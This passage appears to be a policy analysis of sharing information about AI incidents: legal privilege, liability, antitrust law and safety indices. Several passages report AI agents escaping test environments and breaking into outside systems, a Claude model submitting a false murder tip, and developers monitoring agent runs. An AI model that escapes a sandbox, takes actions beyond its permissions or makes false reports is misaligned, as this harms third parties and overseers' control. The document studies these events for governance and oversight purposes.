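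Accepting reports from individual staff would expand the pool of possible reporters from a handful of companies to thousands of people, including those at outside evaluators. The data would not disappear when one company withdrew, and the OpenAI team that saw the warning signs in May could have reported them itself. But the public might still guess which company a report came from, and the company might guess which employee wrote it if only a few people had seen the event. Engineers may also need stronger legal protection than pilots, who usually report their own mistakes, because engineers would often be reporting their employer's.

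Staff reports would also let the intermediary check how complete a company's own reports are. If engineers at F independently describe 12 near misses and F has reported 7 of them, F is probably reporting a little over half of the near misses its staff notice. The estimate would be rough, since 12 events is a small sample and engineers may be more likely to report the ones they think F has left out.

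## Privilege, liability and antitrust law as barriers to sharing safety information

An intermediary can only pass on what developers and their staff are willing to write down and send, and their lawyers may advise against both. Suppose a developer's agents leave a test environment and copy files from a software company, and an engineer writes an honest report. The engineer explains which network setting failed and adds that 40,000 agent runs used the same setting. The engineer also writes that an alert had reached the on-call team nine days earlier, that the team let the test continue, that a manager had postponed the repair to meet a deadline, and that the developer will delay its next release until March. Other developers could use the detail about the network setting immediately, and researchers would want nearly all of the report.

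### Who could obtain the report

The software company could sue the developer. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The passage about the postponed repair would help prove negligence. If the developer had sold shares to the public, investors could use the report to argue that the developer had misled them about safety. Journalists cannot demand documents from a private company, but they can request the report from a public agency that received it.

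Prosecutors could also subpoena the report. On 3 December, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A prompt and thorough investigation would probably count in the developer's favour, while ignoring an alert would probably count against it. Officials said the guidance was meant to make their assessments predictable. The announcement does not mention immunity for companies that report their own failures.

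McGregor gives this exposure as the main reason companies are reluctant to contribute to the AI Incident Database. He points to a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, a verdict that about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the details most useful for prevention, such as what engineers knew and when, are also the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The legal risk is real, but neither McGregor nor Hoefer measures how many reports it prevents.

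McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This may well make the products safer, but it would leave outsiders with no evidence of which failures led to which changes.

### When a company can withhold its own investigation

Two American legal doctrines might let the developer withhold the engineer's report from the software company. The first, attorney-client privilege, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees' answers to questions from their company's lawyers, but held that it does not cover the underlying facts. The developer could withhold the engineer's memo to its lawyers, but the engineer would still have to answer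 if asked under oath when the alert arrived.

Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its consultants prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because a court can order disclosure if the other side has a substantial need for the document and cannot get its equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the court will normally protect the lawyers' own opinions.

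A report that an engineer writes to fix a problem qualifies for neither, and having a law firm commission it may not help. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, affected roughly 100 million US residents, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers who sued the bank wanted Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order a month later, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020).

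The magistrate judge agreed that litigation was likely when Mandiant did its work (ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*). But Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have prepared the report in substantially the same form "but for" the litigation (Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*). It could not show this, because it had retained Mandiant for such emergencies in November 2015 and the law firm's new agreement asked for the same analysis (*District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*). Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for business reasons.

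Other courts have reached similar conclusions. In 2021, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce a report on a hack of its own network, partly because the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. But in 2015, a court let the retailer Target withhold most of the documents from an investigation of its breach done for its lawyers, because Target had run a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes.

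A developer could pay for two investigations, as Target did. But these rulings also give it a reason to limit the lawyers' version to very few people, possibly excluding the engineers who run its agents.

### What sharing does to privilege

A report that qualifies for legal protection can lose that protection when the company shares it. A company that voluntarily shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless the company gives the document to an opponent in litigation or makes it much easier for an opponent to obtain.

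Giving the report to a government agency is also risky, because most federal appeals courts reject "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show a privileged document to an agency and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. But under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, deliberately disclosing a document to a federal agency waives privilege for other documents on the same subject only if fairness requires a court to consider them together.

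There is an exception for parties with a common legal interest, such as two defendants in the same case. Six developers that all want safer agents share a technical and commercial interest, but a court may well decide that it is not a legal one. A developer that sent its lawyers' analysis to NIST or the Frontier Model Forum would therefore risk having to give it to the software company too. It could keep the analysis privileged by sending a separate factual account instead, but the software company could then demand that account.

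### Why lawyers' investigations leave less evidence

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, limited their direct contact with the client's staff, and kept the investigators' conclusions from most employees. Some lawyers wanted no written report. Each step makes it easier to argue that an investigation serves only litigation.

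This is the best evidence that fear of discovery changes what companies record. It comes from interviews, so it shows that the practices exist but not how often they make a later breach more likely. It also concerns ordinary data breaches, and there appears to be no comparable study of AI developers.

The threat of lawsuits does not always stop a developer from sharing safety information. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a detailed report and let outsiders investigate. However, it excluded its handling of the earlier warnings from their investigation, which is what a plaintiff would most want to know about. We don't know whether legal risk was the reason.

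### Four kinds of legal protection

People who call for a "safe harbor" for incident reports can mean very different things. For the engineer's report, they might want to prevent:

- **Enforcement:** a regulator fines the developer on the basis of the report.
- **Civil liability:** the software company wins damages for the break-in.
- **Discovery:** the software company obtains the report and uses it in court.
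- **Public-records requests:** a journalist obtains the report from an agency.

A law can provide one of these protections without the others. For example, California and New York exempt developers' incident reports from their public-records laws, but that exemption alone does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy. Three federal schemes combine the protections in different ways.

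| | Aviation reports to NASA | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The FAA cannot use the report and waives some penalties | Regulators cannot use the protected analysis, but can act on other evidence | Governments cannot use shared information to penalise lawful activity |
| Civil liability | No protection | No protection | Protects monitoring and sharing, not the security failure |
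| Discovery | No statutory privilege, but NASA removes names | Protects the analysis, not the patient's records | Creates no privilege, but sharing with the federal government does not waive one |
| Public-records requests | NASA publishes only anonymised reports | Exempt | Exempt |
| Main exceptions | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations | Some evidence of crimes, after a judge reviews it | Prices, customer lists and future business plans |

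The aviation waiver protects individuals. A pilot who breaks a rule avoids a fine or a suspended licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can record the violation. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so they would gain little from a similar waiver and would benefit more from protection from their employer.

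The patient safety law is closer to what an intermediary for AI developers would need. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong dose and the hospital analyses the error for a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects such analyses from many hospitals. Neither the patient's lawyer nor a regulator can obtain the analysis, but they can still obtain the medical record, question the nurse, and sue. In a criminal case, a judge can allow disclosure of the analysis only after finding that it contains evidence of a crime, that it matters to the case, and that nobody can reasonably get the evidence elsewhere.

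Hospitals have tried to extend this protection to reports that state law requires them to keep. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that it did not cover those reports, even if hospitals also sent them to a patient safety organisation. Under a similar rule for AI, GovAI's recommendation to mandate near-miss reports would conflict with its recommendation to create safe harbors for candid reporting. The more the law required developers to report, the less a protected channel would cover, unless lawmakers wrote both rules together.

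There is little evidence on whether the patient safety law reduces harm. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, but that is their opinion rather than a measure of injuries to patients.

### Whether CISA 2015 covers a developer's own agents

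CISA 2015 offers the widest range of protections, but only for certain information. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can be a security flaw, a way of defeating a security control, or a description of the harm an attack caused. The law defines a threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system. This definition contains no explicit requirement that the attacker be human or come from outside the company.

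The developer could therefore plausibly claim protection for the part of the report explaining how its agents got out and broke into the software company. The law would probably not cover the passages about the ignored alert and the postponed repair, because they describe management rather than a threat. It would probably not cover the false murder tip that a Claude model submitted either, because the model used a public form and defeated no security control. No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions.

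Hoefer points out a related distinction in the federal incident practices of October 2026 between control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem, and cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. Some events are both, but Congress wrote CISA 2015 for cybersecurity incidents. The law's liability protection for sharing with the government also generally requires companies to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a report sent straight to NIST might not qualify.

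The law has also become unreliable. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a second extension on 3 February, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive. A third extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has voted to extend the law through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, as a main obstacle to a long-term renewal.

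In early December 2026, CISA 2015 was still in force but days from expiring. Negotiators were discussing another temporary funding bill that would run until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Such bills have extended the law before, but this one might not.

The lapses are close to a natural experiment on whether legal protection increases sharing. Researchers could compare how many indicators companies shared before, during and after each lapse. But the autumn lapse overlapped with a government shutdown, which may have reduced sharing for other reasons. The winter lapse lasted only four days, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively.

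### When an exchange of information becomes collusion

If the developer sends the report to a competitor, antitrust law also applies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or divide markets, but they usually judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the exchange harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiff can respond that they could have achieved these benefits in a less harmful way.

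In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court considered whether the information the companies exchanged was current, how specific it was, whether it was public, and how often the companies met. Courts also consider how concentrated the market is. An exchange among the few companies that train frontier models would therefore get closer scrutiny than the same exchange among a hundred small firms.

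The European Union's rule is stricter about sharing information on future plans. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's highest court held that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice, and that courts should presume that companies use what they learn from their rivals. If competitors exchange their future prices or output, authorities may not need to prove an effect on the market. Companies can defend a restriction by showing that it brings efficiency gains, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. They must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, without advance approval.

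Neither rule makes it illegal to warn a competitor about a faulty network setting, but a candid report mixes such details with commercially sensitive ones, as the engineer's does.

| Content of the report | Likely antitrust risk | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents got past the network block | Low, because it is technical and about the past | Send it to every developer that may have the same flaw |
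| Last year's near misses across all developers | Low if nobody can identify a company's share | Let an intermediary publish the total |
| Each developer's agent runs last quarter | Uncertain, because the figure may reveal demand or computing capacity | Give it only to the intermediary |
| The plan to delay the release until March | High | Leave it out |
| A planned price rise to pay for monitoring | High | Leave it out |

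A developer can omit the release date from a safety warning without making the warning less useful. The number of agent runs is harder to omit, but an intermediary could receive each developer's figures in confidence, as long as this did not let competitors learn one another's plans.

Agreements to slow development carry much more antitrust risk than warnings about flaws. Developers that warn one another about a flaw can each still decide when to release their next model, but they give up that freedom if they agree that nobody will release one before March. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat agreements to slow development as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A good motive is not in itself a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected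 the public from unsafe buildings, because the Sherman Act does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful.

### Guidance that US agencies withdrew

American companies used to have written guidance on how they could share information with competitors under antitrust law. Policy statements for healthcare, which other industries also followed, described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to manage the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none accounting for more than 25% of any statistic. The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did the same in July.

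In December 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The withdrawals removed companies' assurance that the agencies would leave certain exchanges alone, but they did not make any exchange illegal, since the statute and the court rulings stayed the same.

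Restoring the old antitrust safety zone would do little to help frontier developers. If six of them reported a total of 80 near misses and one accounted for 30, its share would be 37.5%, well above the zone's limit for a single company. An exchange outside the zone could still be lawful, but the companies would need some other assurance that it was.

AI developers can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter. A company describes a planned activity and supplies the supporting documents. The department investigates and then states its current intention, for example that it does not plan to challenge the activity. The letters cover only conduct that has not yet begun, and the department normally publishes them. In 2014, it told the security company CyberPoint that it had no intention of challenging a platform where companies would exchange information about cyberattacks. A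 near-miss exchange for AI developers could follow a similar design.

Such a letter does not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to actual losses for certain joint research and standards work that companies report to the government. Holland & Knight describes the Act's protection as partial.

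### Whether developers need an antitrust exemption

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). AI companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

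Officials reacted sceptically. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, but does not appear to have issued any specific to AI safety by early December.

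*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. The antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were less hostile, but most also opposed a formal exemption and wanted guidance or business review letters instead. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

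The antitrust debate is mostly about slowing development, so it offers little evidence on whether developers can share incident reports. There is no sign that antitrust law forbids the sharing researchers need. Miller, who advises companies on antitrust, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities since 2025 without a special antitrust exemption for AI.

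The fear of private lawsuits is better founded. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his proposal, a plaintiff reportedly sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. The source is a newsletter article written by ChatGPT, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The allegations are unproven and do not concern the exchange of incident reports. But a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to say less to its competitors while the case continues.

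### Candour and the rights of victims

Any protection for the engineer's report disadvantages the software company whose files the agents copied, because the report may be the only document that connects the failed setting, the ignored alert and the manager's decision. If the developer can keep the report secret, the developer may escape responsibility for a break-in it could have prevented, and the public may never learn that it had a warning. A developer could also hide embarrassing documents by routing them through a protected channel.

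Supporters of protection reply that the law can protect the analysis of an incident without protecting the underlying facts, as it does for hospitals. The software company's lawyers could still obtain the agent transcripts, the alert and the manager's emails. US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already makes a similar compromise for repairs. A plaintiff cannot use a company's later fix to prove negligence, but can still use other evidence of the original fault.

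This reply is convincing only if the facts exist outside the protected report. If the manager postponed the repair in a conversation and only the engineer wrote it down, the software company could learn of it only by questioning one of them under oath, and would first have to know what to ask. There may also be too many raw records for a small company to analyse. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to use an AI model for much of the analysis. A victim may also not know whose agents attacked it.

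A safe harbor for AI incidents could address these problems by protecting the developer's analysis only if the developer preserves the original logs and gives the victim a factual timeline of what happened, including earlier warnings and decisions to postpone repairs. Deliberate concealment would end the protection. The developer could then be candid about causes and remedies without depriving the victim of the evidence it needs to sue.

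Nobody knows how much more developers would report under such a rule. A pilot of the kind GovAI recommends could measure this if auditors checked a random sample of each developer's agent runs for incidents before and after the pilot began. A rise in the share of those incidents that developers had already reported would be much better evidence of candour than a rise in the number of reports.

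## Standard disclosures of safety practices and what they measure

A developer whose lawyers will not let it share an incident report may still be willing to describe its safety practices. Researchers could use such descriptions to compare developers with each other, or one developer before and after a change. To do so, they need to know exactly what each company does, when it started, and how consistently it does it.

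### What a disclosure needs to contain

A company that says "We carefully monitor our AI agents and respond quickly to concerning behaviour" could have software that checks every command, or an engineer who reads a few transcripts each week. The company with the software could instead publish a record like this one (the figures are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | Software checks every command an agent issues and alerts staff if the agent tries to reach a blocked address. A person reviews each alert within four hours. |
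| Scope | All agent runs on the company's own computers, including training and testing. Customers' runs are outside the scope. |
| Start date | 3 March 2026 |
| Exceptions | Tests that outside evaluators run; one research team until 30 September, with the security chief's approval |
| Coverage, July to September 2026 | The software monitored 1,840,000 of 2,000,000 runs (92%). Staff reviewed 410 of 500 alerts within four hours (82%). |

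Researchers can use the start date to separate incidents that happened before a practice began from those that happened after. They can use the scope and the number of runs to measure exposure, the denominator of an incident rate.

Companies may prefer not to disclose exceptions to their usual safeguards, but serious failures can happen in those cases. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. A disclosure covering only the usual safeguards could have been accurate but left out the runs that went wrong.

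The coverage figures show what the company does in practice, which a written policy alone does not. If unmonitored runs go wrong as often as monitored ones, this company catches and promptly reviews about 75% of the events its software is designed to flag (0.92 × 0.82). Another company with the same policy might monitor 40% of its runs, yet both could truthfully say they monitor their agents.

Publishing a precise figure also carries a legal risk, because a plaintiff can disprove a figure such as 92% far more easily than a claim that a company monitored "carefully". Companies will therefore probably keep publishing vague statements unless a common standard requires figures.

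### The existing instruments

Most public information about developers' safety practices comes from the developers. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested the model and which safeguards it added. A *safety framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will look for and how it will respond if it finds them. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a model report. The OECD also runs a voluntary questionnaire, the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, which grew out of a G7 agreement.

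*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Instrument | Items | Source of answers | Scoring | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
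| System cards | The developer largely chooses | Developer | None | Public, usually with the model |
| Safety frameworks | The developer chooses, within any legal requirements | Developer | None | Public, with occasional updates |
| SB 53 transparency reports | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | Developer | None | Public by the time the model is deployed, with some redactions |
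| EU model reports | How the company assessed and reduced systemic risks | Developer | None | To the AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |
| Hiroshima Process framework | Standard questionnaire | Developer | None | Public |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 100 indicators | Seven companies wrote their own reports; the index team wrote six | One point per indicator | Public, with the reports |
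| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 37 indicators in six domains | Public documents, journalism, outside tests and a company survey | Seven experts give grades from A to F | Average grades and evidence are public; individual grades are confidential |

None of these instruments appears to require all five fields of the record above. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise, for each new model, the steps they took to follow their own framework, but not to state what share of agent runs a safeguard covered or which teams had an exemption.

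Developers can also publish voluntary documents late or not at all. Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that British lawmakers scrutinized Google's long delay in documenting Gemini 2.5. A researcher who relied on system cards would have lacked data on two of the largest developers.

### Whether the indices measure disclosure or conduct

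The AI Safety Index uses a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Yes | 41 (Google) |
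| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes | Not scored |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.87 | No | 26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | No | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | No | 32 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | No | 18 |

The Transparency Index measures only disclosure. A company earns a point for publishing its whistleblower policy, however weak the policy is. It can also earn a point by stating that it lacks certain information, such as the energy used in training, and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore shows that IBM is very open but not that its models are safe.

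The AI Safety Index is meant to measure how companies behave, but it depends heavily on what they disclose. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. The Institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered its 2026 survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the survey also let respondents supply favourable evidence, and answering it is one of the index's 37 indicators.

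Among the eight companies that appear in both indices, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. The scores alone cannot show whether openness and good practice go together or the AI Safety Index largely measures openness.

Some of the index's indicators concern neither disclosure nor conduct. One records a policy view, namely whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Four others are benchmark results, which describe a model rather than its developer's practices. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a new tracker with the same limitation, since it compares how models behave as agents.

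Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and it cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers. This is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes the developer controls how people use its model. But it doesn't explain a poor grade for governance, since any company can publish a whistleblower policy.

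### Whether graders agree

For the Transparency Index, two members of the team independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Some of that agreement is due to chance. The companies earned only about 31% of the points in the first round, and two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is good, at roughly 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

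Companies then had a chance to respond. They clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. This probably made the scores more accurate, but it also lets a company gain points by putting more effort into answering the index team.

Agreement was lower when scorers had to interpret vaguer promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, and scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of them. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a major cause of disagreement. One indicator required scorers to judge whether a company's documents showed that its trust and safety team had adequate resources or authority.

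Outsiders cannot calculate how closely the AI Safety Index's seven experts agree, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The experts also do not all grade the same domains, and each decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. If one expert gave a company a B and another gave it an F, readers would see only a grade close to the average. The institute could publish the spread of grades for each company and domain without naming the experts.

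### Whether rankings survive other weights

The institute gives its six domains equal weight, but readers can use the published letter grades to try other weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than the other six companies in every domain, so they remain the top three under any weights. Anthropic also stays first under most weights, because OpenAI scores higher only in risk assessment, by a narrow margin.

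The order further down is sensitive to how we average the grades and which domains we include. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, but Alibaba moves ahead if we average the published letter grades instead of the unrounded scores. If we also leave out the domain for current harms, xAI rises from seventh place to fifth. A researcher interested in practices might well leave that domain out because it contains the four model benchmarks. The letter grades are rounded, so differences this small mean little. We also can't tell from this check how the order would change if the experts weighted the indicators within a domain differently.

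*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, similarly reports that different weights and methods of averaging affected a few countries, particularly in the middle of its ranking. A regulator could reasonably use the AI Safety Index to distinguish the top three companies from the others, but should not treat fifth place as better than sixth.

The Transparency Index gives a company the same credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing that it tested the model's risks before release. Equal weighting may suit a general measure of openness, but anyone studying safety practices would do better to take the relevant indicators from the published reports and ignore the total score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects these reports in one place.

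### Whether scores predict anything

No published study appears to have tested whether a company's score on either index predicts its later incidents or any other safety outcome. Such a test could easily mislead if it relied on disclosed incidents. The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence until 3 June 2026 and published its grades in July. By October, the two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had disclosed a series of break-ins by their agents. A researcher who compared the grades with these disclosures might wrongly conclude that companies with better grades tend to have more incidents.

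But these companies had also searched their records and published what they found. A fair test would need an outcome that does not depend on a company's willingness to disclose, such as the share of planted incidents its monitoring detects.

An index also cannot reflect failures that the company has not noticed. When the experts graded Anthropic, neither they nor the company knew about the January break-in by a Claude model.

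### What happens when researchers compare disclosures with events

Two studies have compared the risks that companies or developers name with the harms that later appear in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the larger body of evidence on individual companies. It tests whether the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covered the harms that AI systems went on to cause. Companies registered with the SEC must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements.

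Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the three main public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder who checked 100 incidents agreed closely with the main model (0.92 out of 1, corrected for chance). For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event.

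The researchers then asked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of harm in its filing before the incident or in the next one.

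| Company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or was attacked, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose AI risks mainly when the risks could cost them money. Coverage has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

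Listing a risk before a related incident does not show that a company has become good at anticipating its own failures, because a company that lists many risks will cover many incidents by luck. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year, the filings still covered 54% of system failures in advance, compared with 62% in the real data. The near-total absence of social harms from the filings is harder to attribute to chance, because the filings covered 1% of these harms before the incident, compared with 29% in the shuffled data.

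Incidents also had little effect on what companies wrote. When a company had disclosed the risk both before and after an incident, it left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific revisions in another 44%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the matched incidents.

The study has serious limits as evidence about frontier developers. It excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The incident databases depend on press coverage, and a match shows only that a company named the type of risk, often in a general sentence about AI. Most importantly for a regulator, the study did not measure safety practices, so it can't show whether companies acted on the risks they named.

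The *AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks named in about 460,000 model cards, short documents that developers publish alongside their models, with recorded incidents. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, it found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. Their own study similarly found that companies never disclosed the relevant risk type in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. A developer could respond by adding fraud to the risks it tests for. But a collection of cards this large includes many from small developers, so it provides little evidence about the practices of the few companies at the frontier.

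Some evidence suggests that disclosure can improve conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those records showed what had already happened, whereas most of the AI disclosures in the filings describe what might go wrong.

### The trade-off in standardising disclosures

Researchers can see which developers have changed if all of them answer the same questions each year, but questions about AI go out of date quickly. The 2023 edition of the Transparency Index had no questions about synthetic training data or the protocols that agents use, both of which mattered by 2025. Wan and colleagues therefore kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36, and wrote 55 new ones.

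This makes it hard to interpret Wan and colleagues' main finding, that transparency has deteriorated. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. They had also made some questions stricter and scored several companies for the first time. The number of companies preparing their own reports fell from 14 to seven, and those seven averaged 54 points in 2025, compared with 25 for the other six.

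Some of the decline is real and does not depend on how the index words its questions. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and the Llama 4 report is missing. The size of the decline remains unclear.

The index team could have measured the effect of the stricter questions by scoring the same companies on both the old and new indicators for one year. If the 2025 average on the old indicators had been 50, for example, eight points of the fall from 58 to 41 would reflect changes in what companies disclosed, and the other nine would reflect the stricter questions.

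The AI Safety Index has changed less, with 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. But xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 in the first year it did not answer the survey, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop reflects worse practices and how much reflects less disclosure. The indicators are also dated. They include monitoring and controls during internal use, but none specifically covers whether developers isolate their test environments from the internet, the practice that failed repeatedly in 2026.

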